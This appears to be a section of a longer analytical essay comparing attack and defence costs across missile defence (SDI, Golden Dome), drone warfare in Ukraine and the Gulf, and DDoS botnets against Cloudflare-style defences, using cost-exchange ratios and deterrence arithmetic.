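President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a large research programme on missile defence, in the hope of making nuclear missiles obsolete. In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, his arms control adviser Paul Nitze said that the United States would deploy the new defences only if they were feasible, survivable and cost-effective at the margin. Michael Krepon explains in *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that the last condition meant an addition to the defence had to cost less than the addition to the offence it was meant to offset, so the cost-exchange ratio had to be below 1.

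If a defence fails this test, the attacker can always restore its advantage for less than the defender spent, so it can keep up even with a smaller budget. A defence that passes gives the attacker a reason to stop building missiles. Survivability matters because an attacker would otherwise begin by destroying the defence. Time quoted Nitze's warning that defences that could not survive an attack "would themselves be tempting targets".

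Krepon thinks the test was also a political device. In his account, officials who wanted a treaty with Moscow knew that the ambitious defences would fail the test, and their opponents could hardly argue for a shield that cost more than the missiles. Some supporters of the shield disputed the cost comparison. In 1985, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that most Soviet countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics claimed, and that costs change as technology does. It also cited the opposing Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost 1% to 2% as much as the shield.

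The Heritage paper was right that a cost ratio measured at one time may not hold later, but the ratio for the system now deployed is very poor for the defender. An interceptor costs about $70 million, so firing four or five at one object costs $280 million to $350 million, even if the object is a balloon that costs almost nothing.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious shield, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States from every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system with roughly the capabilities he ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors account for about 60% of that, and without them the total would fall to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026). Even the full system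 "would not be an impenetrable shield" against a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to the budget office (quoted in Federal News Network, *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*, 2026).

The programme's own cost estimate is $185 billion, with completion by 2035. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, replies that the trillion-dollar projections assume a different system from the one he is building. His objection has some merit. At a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Sen King*, David Mosher of the budget office agreed that his office had not estimated the Pentagon's system, because the Pentagon has not published its design, and said that the real cost could be higher or lower. But a cheaper system may protect less. Witnesses at the hearing described prioritising some places over others, and Senator Angus King complained that Congress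 still did not know what the shield would defend.

The space layer is expensive because satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a few are close enough to reach a missile while its engines burn. The American Physical Society calculated that the United States would need at least 1,600 orbiting interceptors to stop one North Korean solid-fuel ICBM, and about 16,000 to stop ten launched together. The budget office assumed that each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. With one interceptor per satellite, being able to stop each additional missile in a salvo would therefore cost around $35 billion every five years. This figure is rough because it combines two different designs, and the same satellites could also be used against missiles launched from elsewhere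 at another time. But an ICBM costs so much less than $35 billion that no plausible correction would let the space layer pass Nitze's test.

Guetlein has accepted much of this reasoning. He told Congress that he would not put the space interceptors into production unless they were affordable. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that he also told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats cannot work over the long term. The stage he plans to finish by 2028 has the narrower purpose of deterring a limited attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders.

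### How a shield can provoke what it is meant to prevent

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, rested on the view that an imperfect missile defence can be worse than none. It allowed each side only limited defences against ICBMs, on the reasoning that defences on one side give the other a reason to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to fear a first strike.

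The salvo formula helps explain the fear. Suppose states A and B each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and A also has 200 interceptors that work 80% of the time. If B strikes first with all its missiles, A stops about 160 and 840 arrive. If A strikes first and destroys 90% of B's missiles on the ground, B has only 100 left to retaliate with. A can fire two interceptors at each, and about four get through. The interceptors therefore stop only about 16% of a full first strike but about 96% of the retaliation.

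The rival can see this too, so it may launch early in a crisis, before it loses its missiles. In calmer times it can build more. With 2,600 missiles it would have 260 left after the same first strike, and about 100 of those would get past the shield, as many as would have arrived from its original 1,000 missiles with no shield. The two sides would then have bought 200 interceptors and 1,600 missiles without making either of them safer.

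Four nuclear explosions would still be a disaster for the state that struck first, so a cautious government would not attack even then. The argument depends more on what the rival's planners fear. New weapons take a decade or more to build, which encourages planners to prepare for the most effective shield the other side might develop. In February 1985, a senior US official wrote that Moscow was threatening to build up its ICBMs if the American shield went ahead, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on Nitze's speech.

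After the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, later administrations still avoided building defences useful against Russia or China, partly in the hope that both would become more cooperative, as Trachtenberg (2025) points out in *Defending America*. Russia has nevertheless announced several new delivery systems, and China appears to be building hundreds of missile silos, so supporters of missile defence can argue that American restraint achieved nothing. The American Physical Society answers that the US programme had no fixed limit and that its interceptors could outnumber the Chinese missiles left after a US first strike. China may have had other reasons to expand its arsenal, and the timing alone doesn't show how much US missile defence contributed.

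### What deterrence by punishment needs

US policy still relies on the threat of retaliation to prevent a Russian or Chinese nuclear attack. Retaliation has a great advantage over interception because it does not need to grow with the attack. A state with 50 warheads that are certain to survive can threaten the same destruction whether its enemy has 100 missiles or 10,000. The threat works only under three conditions.

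- The victim must be able to identify the attacker. ICBMs make this easy, since infrared satellites detect a launch within about a minute and radars then follow the path. A weapon hidden in a ship or truck would leave a much harder problem.
- The means of reprisal must survive the attack. This is why nuclear states put missiles on submarines and on vehicles that can move and hide.
- The attacker must mind the reprisal. Governments usually do, because they have cities, armies and their own hold on power to lose. US intelligence agencies believe that North Korea built its weapons chiefly to preserve its regime, which makes it dangerous but also gives it a great deal to lose.

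Even when all three conditions hold, deterrence does not prevent accidents or limit the damage if it fails. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949 without a nuclear war, but this is weaker evidence that deterrence works than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in each of those 77 years, there would still have been a 46% chance of no nuclear war.

### The attacker's dilemma

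Retaliation is one way to discourage attacks by making them too risky for the attacker. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, formalizes this idea in cryptography. Cryptographers had usually assumed that participants either follow the rules or break them in any way they can. The paper describes someone in between, a *covert adversary*, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. A system can deter such an adversary without making cheating impossible, provided it catches cheats with a high enough probability, which the paper calls the deterrence factor *ε*.

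If a successful cheat gains *G*, and one who is caught gains nothing and loses *L*, cheating pays only when

(1 − *ε*) × *G* > *ε* × *L*

A penalty above $1 million is enough to deter someone who would gain $1 million and has a 50% chance of being caught. If the chance is 10%, the penalty must exceed $9 million, and if it is 1%, the penalty must exceed $99 million.

Security specialists have used similar reasoning to reverse the old complaint that a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once. Richard Bejtlich wrote in 2009 that an intruder inside a network must avoid every mistake, because the defender needs to notice only one sign. David Bianco called this the "attacker's dilemma". If an operation takes five steps and the defender has a 20% chance of noticing each, the chance of noticing at least one is 67%. Larger operations are also easier to notice, and any accomplice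 might inform on the others. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention a related suggestion by the political scientist Jon Lindsay that the difficulty of attacking anonymously and of tracing attacks may change with scale in a way that ultimately favours defenders.

This argument applies best to states and large organisations. A secret weapons programme with 50 participants, each with a 2% chance of exposing it, has a 64% chance of being exposed. A lone attacker has no accomplices who could expose the plan. Someone who plans a single attack also leaves fewer traces than a criminal who attacks every week, and an investigation that begins after a ruinous attack cannot prevent the harm it caused.

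Small attackers also have less to lose, so deterring them requires a higher chance of catching them. A company that stands to lose $100 million will pass up a dishonest gain of $1 million if the chance of being caught is just over 1%. For a person with only $100,000 to lose, the chance would have to be above 91%. Prison threatens people with losing far more than their savings, which is one reason ordinary law enforcement deters many people despite catching far fewer than 91% of offenders. It deters attackers abroad much less. If investigators identify half of them but the police can arrest only one in 20 of those, the chance of punishment is 2.5%, and the penalty must be at least 39 times the gain. Governments can sometimes make up for part of this weakness by punishing a state that shelters attackers, if that state has the power to stop them.

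The victim of an attack also has many more suspects when hundreds of actors hold a weapon than when nine states do, so it is more likely to retaliate against the wrong one. An attacker may even cause this mistake deliberately to start a war between two of its enemies.

Some people do not respond to threats, whether from spite, an old grievance or a false belief that they will escape. Suppose this is true of 1% of those who hold a weapon. Among nine holders, the chance that at least one cannot be deterred is about 9%. Among 500, it is over 99%, and the expected number is five. Threats would restrain the other 495, greatly reducing the expected number of attacks, but only a defence that physically stops an attack or limits its damage can protect anyone from those five.

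## Cheap drones and cheap interceptors

Defending against long-range attack drones is the opposite of defending against nuclear missiles in three respects: each drone does limited damage, attackers send them in the thousands, and defenders have found a cheap way to bring many of them down. Ukraine is the best-documented case. Since 2022 Russia has attacked it with one-way attack drones, which are small unmanned aircraft that fly to a programmed target and explode. The main type is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia now builds as the Geran-2. It is propeller-driven, with a top speed of about 185 km/h and a range of 2,000 km, and it carries 40 to 50 kg of explosive.

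Nearly all the figures for interceptions come from the Ukrainian armed forces, which have reason to appear effective to Ukrainians and short of weapons to supporters abroad, so the figures could be too high or too low. The drones they count as stopped include some that they jammed rather than shot down, and often unarmed decoys.

### From missiles to interceptor drones

Estimates of a Shahed's price run from $20,000 to $80,000, and Ukraine's United24 Media says it can exceed $100,000. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses $35,000. About 90% of the drones Russia launched up to December 2024 failed to reach their targets, so each target struck cost about $350,000. Russia's most cost-effective missile reached its target far more often but cost about $1 million per target struck, so the drone was still Russia's cheapest weapon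 by this measure.

Ukraine could not stop the drones with missiles alone. A Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million, and a round for NASAMS, a medium-range system, costs slightly over $1 million. Missiles were also scarce. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, Just Security reports, while Ukraine fired about 700 in the four winter months of 2025–26.

Ukrainian crews therefore also used truck-mounted machine guns and electronic warfare, which jams or falsifies the satellite signals that guide a drone. But starting in September 2024, Russia raised its launches from about 200 a week to more than 1,000, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that the share of long-range drones Ukraine stopped fell from 98% in February 2025 to 80% by October.

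Interceptor drones are small, fast aircraft, usually quadcopters, that a pilot steers into the target or detonates beside it. They became a priority in late 2024, according to C-UAS Hub. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts output at 100,000 in 2025, and the government claimed another 40,000 in January 2026. By February, interceptors accounted for a third of all the air targets Ukraine destroyed and more than 70% of the Shaheds brought down over the capital, according to Ukrainian officers quoted by C4ISRNET (2026). In May, Russia launched more drones than in any previous month, and Ukraine stopped 91.5% of them.

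### What one kill costs

Some shots miss, so a kill costs more than the price of one weapon. The cost per kill is the unit price divided by the chance of a hit, plus a share of the cost of radar and crew. The table leaves out radar and crew costs and uses $35,000 as the price of the target.

| Weapon | Unit price | Chance of a kill | Cost per kill | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3 million | 90% (assumed) | $3.3 million | 95 |
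| NASAMS missile | $1 million | 90% (assumed) | $1.1 million | 32 |
| Interceptor drone, claimed success rate | $4,000 | 60% | $6,700 | 0.19 |
| Interceptor drone, kills per sortie | $4,000 | 24% | $16,800 | 0.48 |

The two success rates for interceptor drones come from Ukrainian officials. The security council claims that more than 60% of missions succeed. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then the commander-in-chief, said that interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, a success rate of about 24%. Both rates can be correct if many interceptors never found a target and some of those landed again. The ratio is below 1 at either rate, so on these figures the interceptor drone passes Nitze's test against propeller drones, while the Patriot fails it by a wide margin.

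Radar and crew can add more to the cost of each kill than missed shots do. Suppose a team and its radar cost $1 million a year. If the team brings down 100 drones a year, this expense adds $10,000 to the cost of each kill and, at a 24% success rate, raises the cost ratio from 0.48 to 0.77. If only 20 drones come within reach and the team brings them all down, the expense adds $50,000 per kill and the ratio rises to 1.9.

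Decoys also worsen the ratio. Russia sends foam-and-plywood models, the Gerbera and the Parody, to draw fire and clutter radar screens. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 launches that month, 40% of them decoys. A team that spends $16,800 to bring down a decoy has probably spent more than it cost Russia. Ukrainian military intelligence believes Russia planned to make 50,000 decoys and 60,000 strike drones in 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026).

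### The change to jet engines

Russia then made its drones faster. The jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 can reach 500 and 600 km/h, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). An interceptor flying at 300 km/h can close a 5 km gap on a 185 km/h propeller drone in under three minutes, but it cannot catch the jet-powered drones from behind at those speeds.

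Faster drones also leave interceptor crews less time to respond. The Sting, a typical interceptor that costs about $2,300, can operate up to roughly 25 km away. A propeller drone flying straight over its crew would be within reach for about 16 minutes, and a 500 km/h jet drone for six. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut gunners' reaction time from about a minute to six seconds. The increase in speed alone would cut a minute only to about 22 seconds, so six seconds is probably the worst case.

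Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026). On 1 July Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, said that interceptors limited to 300 km/h could not catch these drones and that Ukraine needed missiles again. The table shows the effect. All its interception rates are based on Ukrainian military data.

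| Period | Drones launched | Stopped, all types | Stopped, propeller drones | Stopped, jets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5,312 | 80% | – | – |
| May 2026 | 7,500 to 8,100 | 91.5% | – | – |
| October 2026 | 6,473 | 75% | 89% | 66% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | over 1,900 | 83% | 91% | 77% |

(The count for October 2026 appears to leave out decoys. In the last row, the propeller column includes them.)

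Ukraine's defence against propeller drones had hardly weakened. The overall interception rate fell because jet drones had become about 60% of those launched. The General Staff's October figures in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) imply that 1,614 drones got past the defences that month. In April, 722 got through and Russia hit 595 targets, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026).

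Jet drones are more expensive and harder to build than propeller drones. Russia launched about 6,100 long-range drones a month in the first half of 2026 and 5,300 a month from July to October. Whether the change to jets was worthwhile depends on how much more they cost. In October 34% of jets got through, against 11% of propeller drones, so a jet was better value unless it cost more than about three times as much. By late November the defence against jets had improved by about 11 percentage points, which lowered the break-even price to about two and a half times that of a propeller drone, though more than a fifth of jets still got through.

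### How long each answer took

| New threat | When it began | Answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 propeller drones a week | Build-up from September 2024 | Interceptor drones make a third of kills, February 2026 | About 17 months |
| Effective interceptor drones | February to May 2026 | Jets in large numbers, July 2026 | 2 to 5 months |
| Jet-powered drones | First used June 2025, in large numbers July 2026 | First jet-powered interceptor enters service, August 2026 | 14 months from first use, with mass production still to come |

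Russia had already been using jet drones for a year when it began to launch them in large numbers, so it was not as quick as it looks here. Ukraine had the same year of warning. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* blames Ukrainian leaders for failing to anticipate the jets. Andriy Hrytsenyuk, head of the government's defence technology cluster Brave1, says the cluster began funding interceptors against them in summer 2025. Both accounts can be true if Ukraine had prototypes but had not prepared factories and crews. In UA.News' *Ukraine is using seven types of interceptor drones against Shahed jet drones*, Hrytsenyuk says that increasing production of the first interceptors took half a year, and that he expects the new ones to take more than "days or weeks".

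The autumn recovery was also still expensive. The General Staff said in October that fighter aircraft, including F-16s and Mirages, played a key role against the jet drones, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. *Four Years On* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that F-16s had destroyed well over 2,500 Russian drones and decoys, but that Ukraine could not sustain that rate of flying. An engineer working on the new interceptors told the Kyiv Independent that they cost little more than the old ones. If so, the cost ratio will favour Ukraine again once it has enough of them, at least until Russia adapts again. Some Russian drones already carry infrared lights that dazzle a pursuing pilot's camera, and a few carry air-to-air missiles.

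### Spread-out targets and massed raids

Ukraine's guns and interceptors are cheap to use, but each team covers only a small area, so a given drone is unlikely to pass within reach of any one team. RUSI explains that they work because Ukraine has placed a great many teams in deep belts behind its borders and front lines. This requires a lot of people and good sensors. The commander of one of Ukraine's best interceptor units told C4ISRNET that radar was limiting the unit more than the drones were.

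Russia has the same problem when defending. Ukraine sends hundreds of drones per wave, several times a week, mainly at oil and gas sites. Russian forces stop most of them, but the sites are scattered across an enormous country, burn easily and are hard to protect. About 10% of the drones reach their targets when the defences are saturated or broken through, according to a RUSI study reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. That has been enough to cause serious damage regularly. Countering the drones, including those it shoots down, has also forced Russia to move air defences from the front to the interior, and more Ukrainian drones now get through to its supply routes near the front.

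Raids can also include more drones than crews can handle in the time available. If a crew can deal with only two drones while a wave passes, having a hundred interceptors in store does not help it stop a third. CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos*, a statistical analysis of Russian attacks, found that modest increases in salvo size had little effect on the share stopped, while extremely large salvos had more. It also found that faster weapons were harder to shoot down, which agrees with what happened when Russia introduced jets.

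### The Gulf, 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran tested richer defenders who had few cheap interceptors. Iran attacked the Gulf states with Shahed-type drones. Reuters (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates, the most heavily attacked in the early counts, said that by 3 March it had detected 812 drones and intercepted 755, or 93%, while Qatar had intercepted 24 of 39. Defence Leaders gives a later Emirati count of 1,359 drones intercepted out of 1,440, so by these counts the Emirates stopped 96% of the drones that arrived in between. These figures also come from governments under attack, which have reasons to reassure residents and investors.

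The few drones that got through could still do costly damage. Zawya's *Iranian attacks on Gulf civilian infrastructure continue* reports that drones struck fuel tanks at the port of Salalah in Oman, and that two fell near Dubai's main airport and injured four people. American and Gulf forces brought in Ukrainian interceptors and specialists. Times of Israel's *Kuwait, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia come under attack as Middle East tensions flare* (2026) reports that the attacks continued into mid-November, when Iran struck at Kuwait and Bahrain.

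Defending the Gulf probably weakened Ukraine's defence against ballistic missiles. RUSI reports that American and Gulf forces used large numbers of Patriot missiles against Iranian missiles, and often against drones, which made Patriot missiles scarce worldwide. Ukraine's only effective defences against ballistic missiles are Patriot and the French-Italian SAMP/T. Ukraine stopped 37% of ballistic missiles in the first quarter of 2026 but only 17% in April, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung thinks the shortage is the likely reason. Ukraine stopped none of the ballistic missiles in an attack on 6 July.

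The cost-exchange ratio is an incomplete measure of air defence. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, agrees that nobody should use a Patriot against a $500 drone, but argues that the main problem is stopping attacks reliably where failure is intolerable. An expensive missile may be worth firing if the alternative is losing a power station. But when missiles are scarce, the bigger concern with firing one at a drone is having one fewer to stop ballistic missiles.

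### Could defensive drones fill the sky?

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that interceptor missiles could reach saturation around a ship, but they thought drones might do better because they could coordinate their movements closely, wait in the air around the target, and each fight several attackers in turn. If so, as the swarms on both sides grew, the attacker would benefit at first and the defender later.

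The war in Ukraine does not test the conjecture, because a test would require both sides to grow in proportion, and Ukraine's interceptors multiplied faster than Russia's drones. Between October 2025 and May 2026 both sides used more drones, yet the number that Ukraine failed to stop fell from 1,070 to about 650. This is consistent with the conjecture, but the formula for missile salvos would also predict it. If each interception attempt works 60% of the time, the formula gives a leak-through rate of 20% with 1.8 attempts per drone and 8.5% with 2.7. Allowing for the larger raids in May, Ukraine needed only slightly more than twice as many attempts in total to make that improvement, and its interceptor production had grown by more than that.

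Kyiv is the closest example of a densely defended target. In June 2026 Ukraine stopped 90.1% of drones overall but 93% to 96% in the major attacks on the capital, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. At those rates, 20 to 35 drones from a raid of 500 would still get through. Kyiv also has better missiles and guns than other cities, so its higher interception rate can't be attributed to interceptor drones alone.

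Today's interceptors also lack the abilities the conjecture depends on. Most destroy themselves with their first target, and each needs a pilot. AI guidance could let one person supervise many interceptors, but it had achieved little by March 2026. C4ISRNET found that pilots still flew mostly by hand, and a unit commander said that AI features "are nice, but sometimes they just aren't working". By summer some gun turrets aimed automatically. Published accounts attribute Russia's gains in 2026 to jet engines and describe no comparable effect from AI. The conjecture remains open, and the arrival of jets shows that a defender close to saturation against one type of drone may have to start again against the next.

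### Small groups and places without air defence

Non-state groups use such drones too. The Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran that holds part of Yemen, were sending them into Saudi Arabia in November 2026, and militias have used them against American troops. RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK* describes the Coyote, a $100,000 American interceptor that regularly hit its targets in tests by 2020. In Syria in 2023, Coyotes brought down several drones in one attack, but another got through and injured allied Kurdish fighters. The United States has one of the world's richest armed forces, but years after those tests it had still not deployed the Coyote widely when a series of drone attacks injured two dozen of its soldiers.

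Most civilian sites have no air defence, and the low cost per kill in Ukraine would not apply to them. Ukrainian teams can spread the cost of radar and crew over many drones because Russia attacks almost every night. The same team costs $1 million a year, so using it to guard a power substation that is attacked by one drone every ten years would cost $10 million per kill. Few governments would pay that for every substation, so most have to rely more on finding attackers before they strike, and on limiting the damage with spare equipment and quick repairs.

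Where targets are undefended, damage grows in proportion to the number of attackers. A group could buy ten drones at $35,000 each, or $350,000 in total, and attack any undefended target within range. The result would probably be a local disaster that a country could absorb. If a hundred such groups attacked and every drone hit a different target, they would hit 1,000 targets, more than Russia hit in Ukraine in all of April 2026. A defence that stopped 95% of the drones everywhere would reduce that to 50, but it would require teams at places that may never be attacked.

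## Traffic floods from hijacked devices

Defending websites against traffic floods is cheaper than defending places with interceptor drones, because the same equipment can protect a bank's website one minute and a school's the next, while a drone crew can protect only what is within its reach. Traffic floods are therefore the case that most favours the claim.

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack uses many machines at once to send an online service more traffic than it can handle, so real users cannot get through. Most of the machines are routers, web cameras, video recorders and TV boxes whose owners do not know that someone else controls them. A network of such machines is called a botnet, and its operators often rent it out. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) puts the price of renting part of Aisuru, then the largest botnet, at a few hundred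 to a few thousand dollars. Individuals can also run a botnet without a state's resources. The prime suspects behind Kimwolf, a botnet related to Aisuru, were a 22-year-old in Canada and a 15-year-old in Germany, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs.

Most figures on these attacks come from companies that sell protection against them, especially Cloudflare, which says it protects more than 20% of the web. These companies have reason to exaggerate how dangerous the attacks are and how completely their defences stop them.

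### How the defence works

In *How Cloudflare auto-mitigated world record 3.8 Tbps DDoS attack*, Arora, Bohrer and colleagues compare a site's internet connection to a water pipe. When an attacker sends more data than the pipe can carry, legitimate and malicious data are both lost at the entrance, so a filter at the site's end cannot help. The defender has to stop the flood before it converges on the pipe, which takes three steps.

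1. **Splitting the flood.** Many data centres around the world announce the same internet address, a technique known as anycast, and each packet of data goes to the nearest one. A hijacked camera in London therefore reaches a server in London, and one in Dallas reaches a server in Dallas.
2. **Filtering near the sources.** Each server samples the incoming packets and looks for features that the attack packets share, such as their port numbers or protocol. Software picks the combination of features that best matches the attack and installs a rule that discards matching packets as they arrive. The servers pass what they have learned to one another, and the rule expires after the attack.
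3. **Using spare capacity.** A website sends out far more data than it receives, but network links have the same capacity in both directions. The inbound side is therefore mostly empty, and the provider can use it to absorb floods.

In May 2025 an attack on a hosting company peaked at 7.3 terabits (7,300 gigabits) per second. Yoachimik (2025), in *Defending the Internet*, reports that it came from 122,145 addresses in 161 countries and that 477 data centres blocked it. An even split would have sent each data centre about 15 gigabits per second (Gbps). Cloudflare (2026), in its report on the first half of the year, estimates that 100 Gbps can knock most unprotected data centres offline, so traffic that would have overwhelmed one data centre was manageable when split among many. The real split was less even, because Brazil and Vietnam each supplied about a quarter of the traffic.

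Unlike a missile interceptor, a filtering rule is not used up, whether it discards a thousand packets or a billion. The provider has already paid for its inbound capacity, so stopping one more attack costs very little as long as the attack fits within that capacity. Cloudflare offers this protection free and without limit, and funds the network with revenue from other services.

### Why pooling makes it cheap

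Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers and each is under attack 1% of the time. If each customer bought its own protection, they would need capacity for 10,000 attacks in total, nearly all of it idle. On average, only about 100 customers are under attack at once, so the provider needs capacity for about 100 attacks, plus a margin because the number fluctuates. The more customers it has, the smaller that margin is as a share of total capacity. The table assumes that all attacks are the same size and independent of one another.

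| Customers in the pool | Average number of attacks at once | Capacity needed to cope 99.9% of the time | Capacity per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 attack | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 attacks | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 132 attacks | 0.013 |

Customers also pool information through Cloudflare, which can block a botnet for all of them once it has attacked one. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that nearly 70% of the attacks made with web requests in the third quarter of 2025 came from botnets the company already knew. This kind of sharing among defenders determined the outcome in the software-flaw model.

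The assumption that attacks are independent is the weak point, because wars and political disputes set off many attacks at once. Within 72 hours of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, security researchers recorded 149 attacks claimed by activist hackers against 110 organisations, nearly half of them government bodies, in 16 countries. If a crisis led attackers to flood 5% of the 10,000 customers at the same time, the provider would face 500 attacks but have capacity for only 132.

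The attackers' combined capacity is also limited, because they draw on the same devices. KrebsOnSecurity describes several new botnets copying Kimwolf's way of spreading and competing for the same pool of vulnerable machines. A camera that floods two targets at once sends less to each, so doubling the number of people renting botnets does not double the traffic. Total traffic depends much more on the number of devices that can be hijacked than on the number of attackers, unlike with most weapons, where each new attacker adds weapons of its own.

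SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, received 15.72 Tbps from over 500,000 addresses in October 2025, or about 31 megabits per second (Mbps) from each. At that rate, filling the 500 Tbps that Cloudflare says its network can carry would take roughly 16 million devices, about five times as many as the four largest botnets held in March 2026. Fewer would be enough if they were concentrated near a few data centres. Attackers can also send small requests in the victim's name to badly configured servers, which then send the victim replies tens or hundreds of times larger.

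### From Mirai to Aisuru

Mirai showed in 2016 how much damage hijacked household devices could do. That September it flooded Krebs's website with about 0.62 Tbps of traffic, one of the largest attacks seen until then. Its creators then published the code, and criminals have built on it ever since. In August 2026 Cloudflare still attributed 57 petabytes of blocked traffic to Mirai and its variants, about a fifth of all the traffic it blocked at the network level that quarter.

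The later records in the table all come from Cloudflare, including those reported in Hackread's *Cloudflare Mitigates Largest Ever Recorded DDoS Attack at 11.5 Tbps* and by The Hacker News (2026).

| Date | Peak (Tbps) | Duration | Source of the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 0.62 | – | Mirai |
| Autumn 2024 | 3.8 | 65 seconds | Probably hijacked home routers |
| May 2025 | 7.3 | 45 seconds | 122,145 addresses |
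| Summer 2025 | 11.5 | about 35 seconds | Household devices and cloud servers |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 29.7 | – | Aisuru |
| November 2025 | 31.4 | 35 seconds | Aisuru and Kimwolf |

The record attack size grew about fiftyfold in nine years, and more than eightfold between autumn 2024 and November 2025. Even so, the largest attack would have used about 6% of the capacity Cloudflare reported in 2026.

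Other organisations give similar figures for attack size. Akamai (2026), a competitor of Cloudflare, puts the largest attacks by Aisuru and Kimwolf at over 30 Tbps. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) gives about 30 Tbps, but Akamai and Cloudflare both helped with that investigation and may have supplied the number.

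There is much less evidence on how well the defence works. Cloudflare's reports count only the attacks it blocked, so they don't show what share got through. Arora and colleagues describe "almost instant mitigation" without giving a time in seconds. But a defence that needed several minutes would have missed the record attacks completely. Most ordinary attacks are also short, and 96% of those in the third quarter of 2026 ended within ten minutes (Cloudflare, 2026). If Cloudflare's customers stayed online, it must have responded within seconds.

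### Going after the botnets

The response to the botnets themselves was much slower. Aisuru emerged in late 2024. On 19 March 2026 the American authorities seized internet domains and servers used by the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the people suspected of running them. The four had hijacked more than three million devices, and by then Aisuru alone had issued over 200,000 attack commands.

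It is hard to tell how much the operation achieved. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026) reports that Cloudflare counted 219 attacks above 1 Tbps in the last quarter of 2025, 130 in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, which Cloudflare thinks may reflect the seizures. The timing fits that explanation poorly, because the number first rose sixfold in the three months after the seizures. Even after the fall, it was higher than at the end of 2025. Meanwhile, new botnets had appeared, and Cloudflare blocked three times as many network-level attacks as a year earlier, nearly all of them small.

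Few of the people who pay for attacks are punished. Operation PowerOFF, a 21-country campaign, targeted over 75,000 customers of attack-for-hire sites in 2026 and led to four arrests. One arrest for about every 19,000 customers is little deterrent. The police also buy search advertisements warning people who look for these services that the attacks are illegal, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown on DDoS-for-hire*. These warnings may work better on curious teenagers than on professional extortionists.

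### Who remains exposed

Even a small attack can still take an organisation offline if it relies on its own equipment or on a provider with too little capacity. Cloudflare estimates that 100 Mbps can overwhelm a website or server, and attack-for-hire services supply that easily. The victims of these services include schools, government agencies and gaming platforms. Some services that call in help only after an attack begins are also exposed, since the flood may end before the help arrives. Recovery can take hours or days, and some victims of the four botnets reported tens of thousands of dollars in losses and expenses.

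Free protection leaves these gaps partly because someone has to set it up and partly because it suits some services better than others. Online games and internet phone calls use the same kind of packets as many floods, so a crude filter can block players and callers along with the attack.

Attacks can also disrupt the internet providers that connect the hijacked devices. Yoachimik and Pacheco cite reporting by KrebsOnSecurity that Aisuru's traffic disrupted American providers that were not its targets, because so much of it passed through their networks. Filters at the target do not protect these providers. The owner of a hijacked TV box may notice nothing and has little reason to replace it, and its maker loses nothing by leaving open the software flaws that let attackers in. Cheap defence at the target therefore does little to reduce the number of devices available for attacks.

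### Dependence on a few companies

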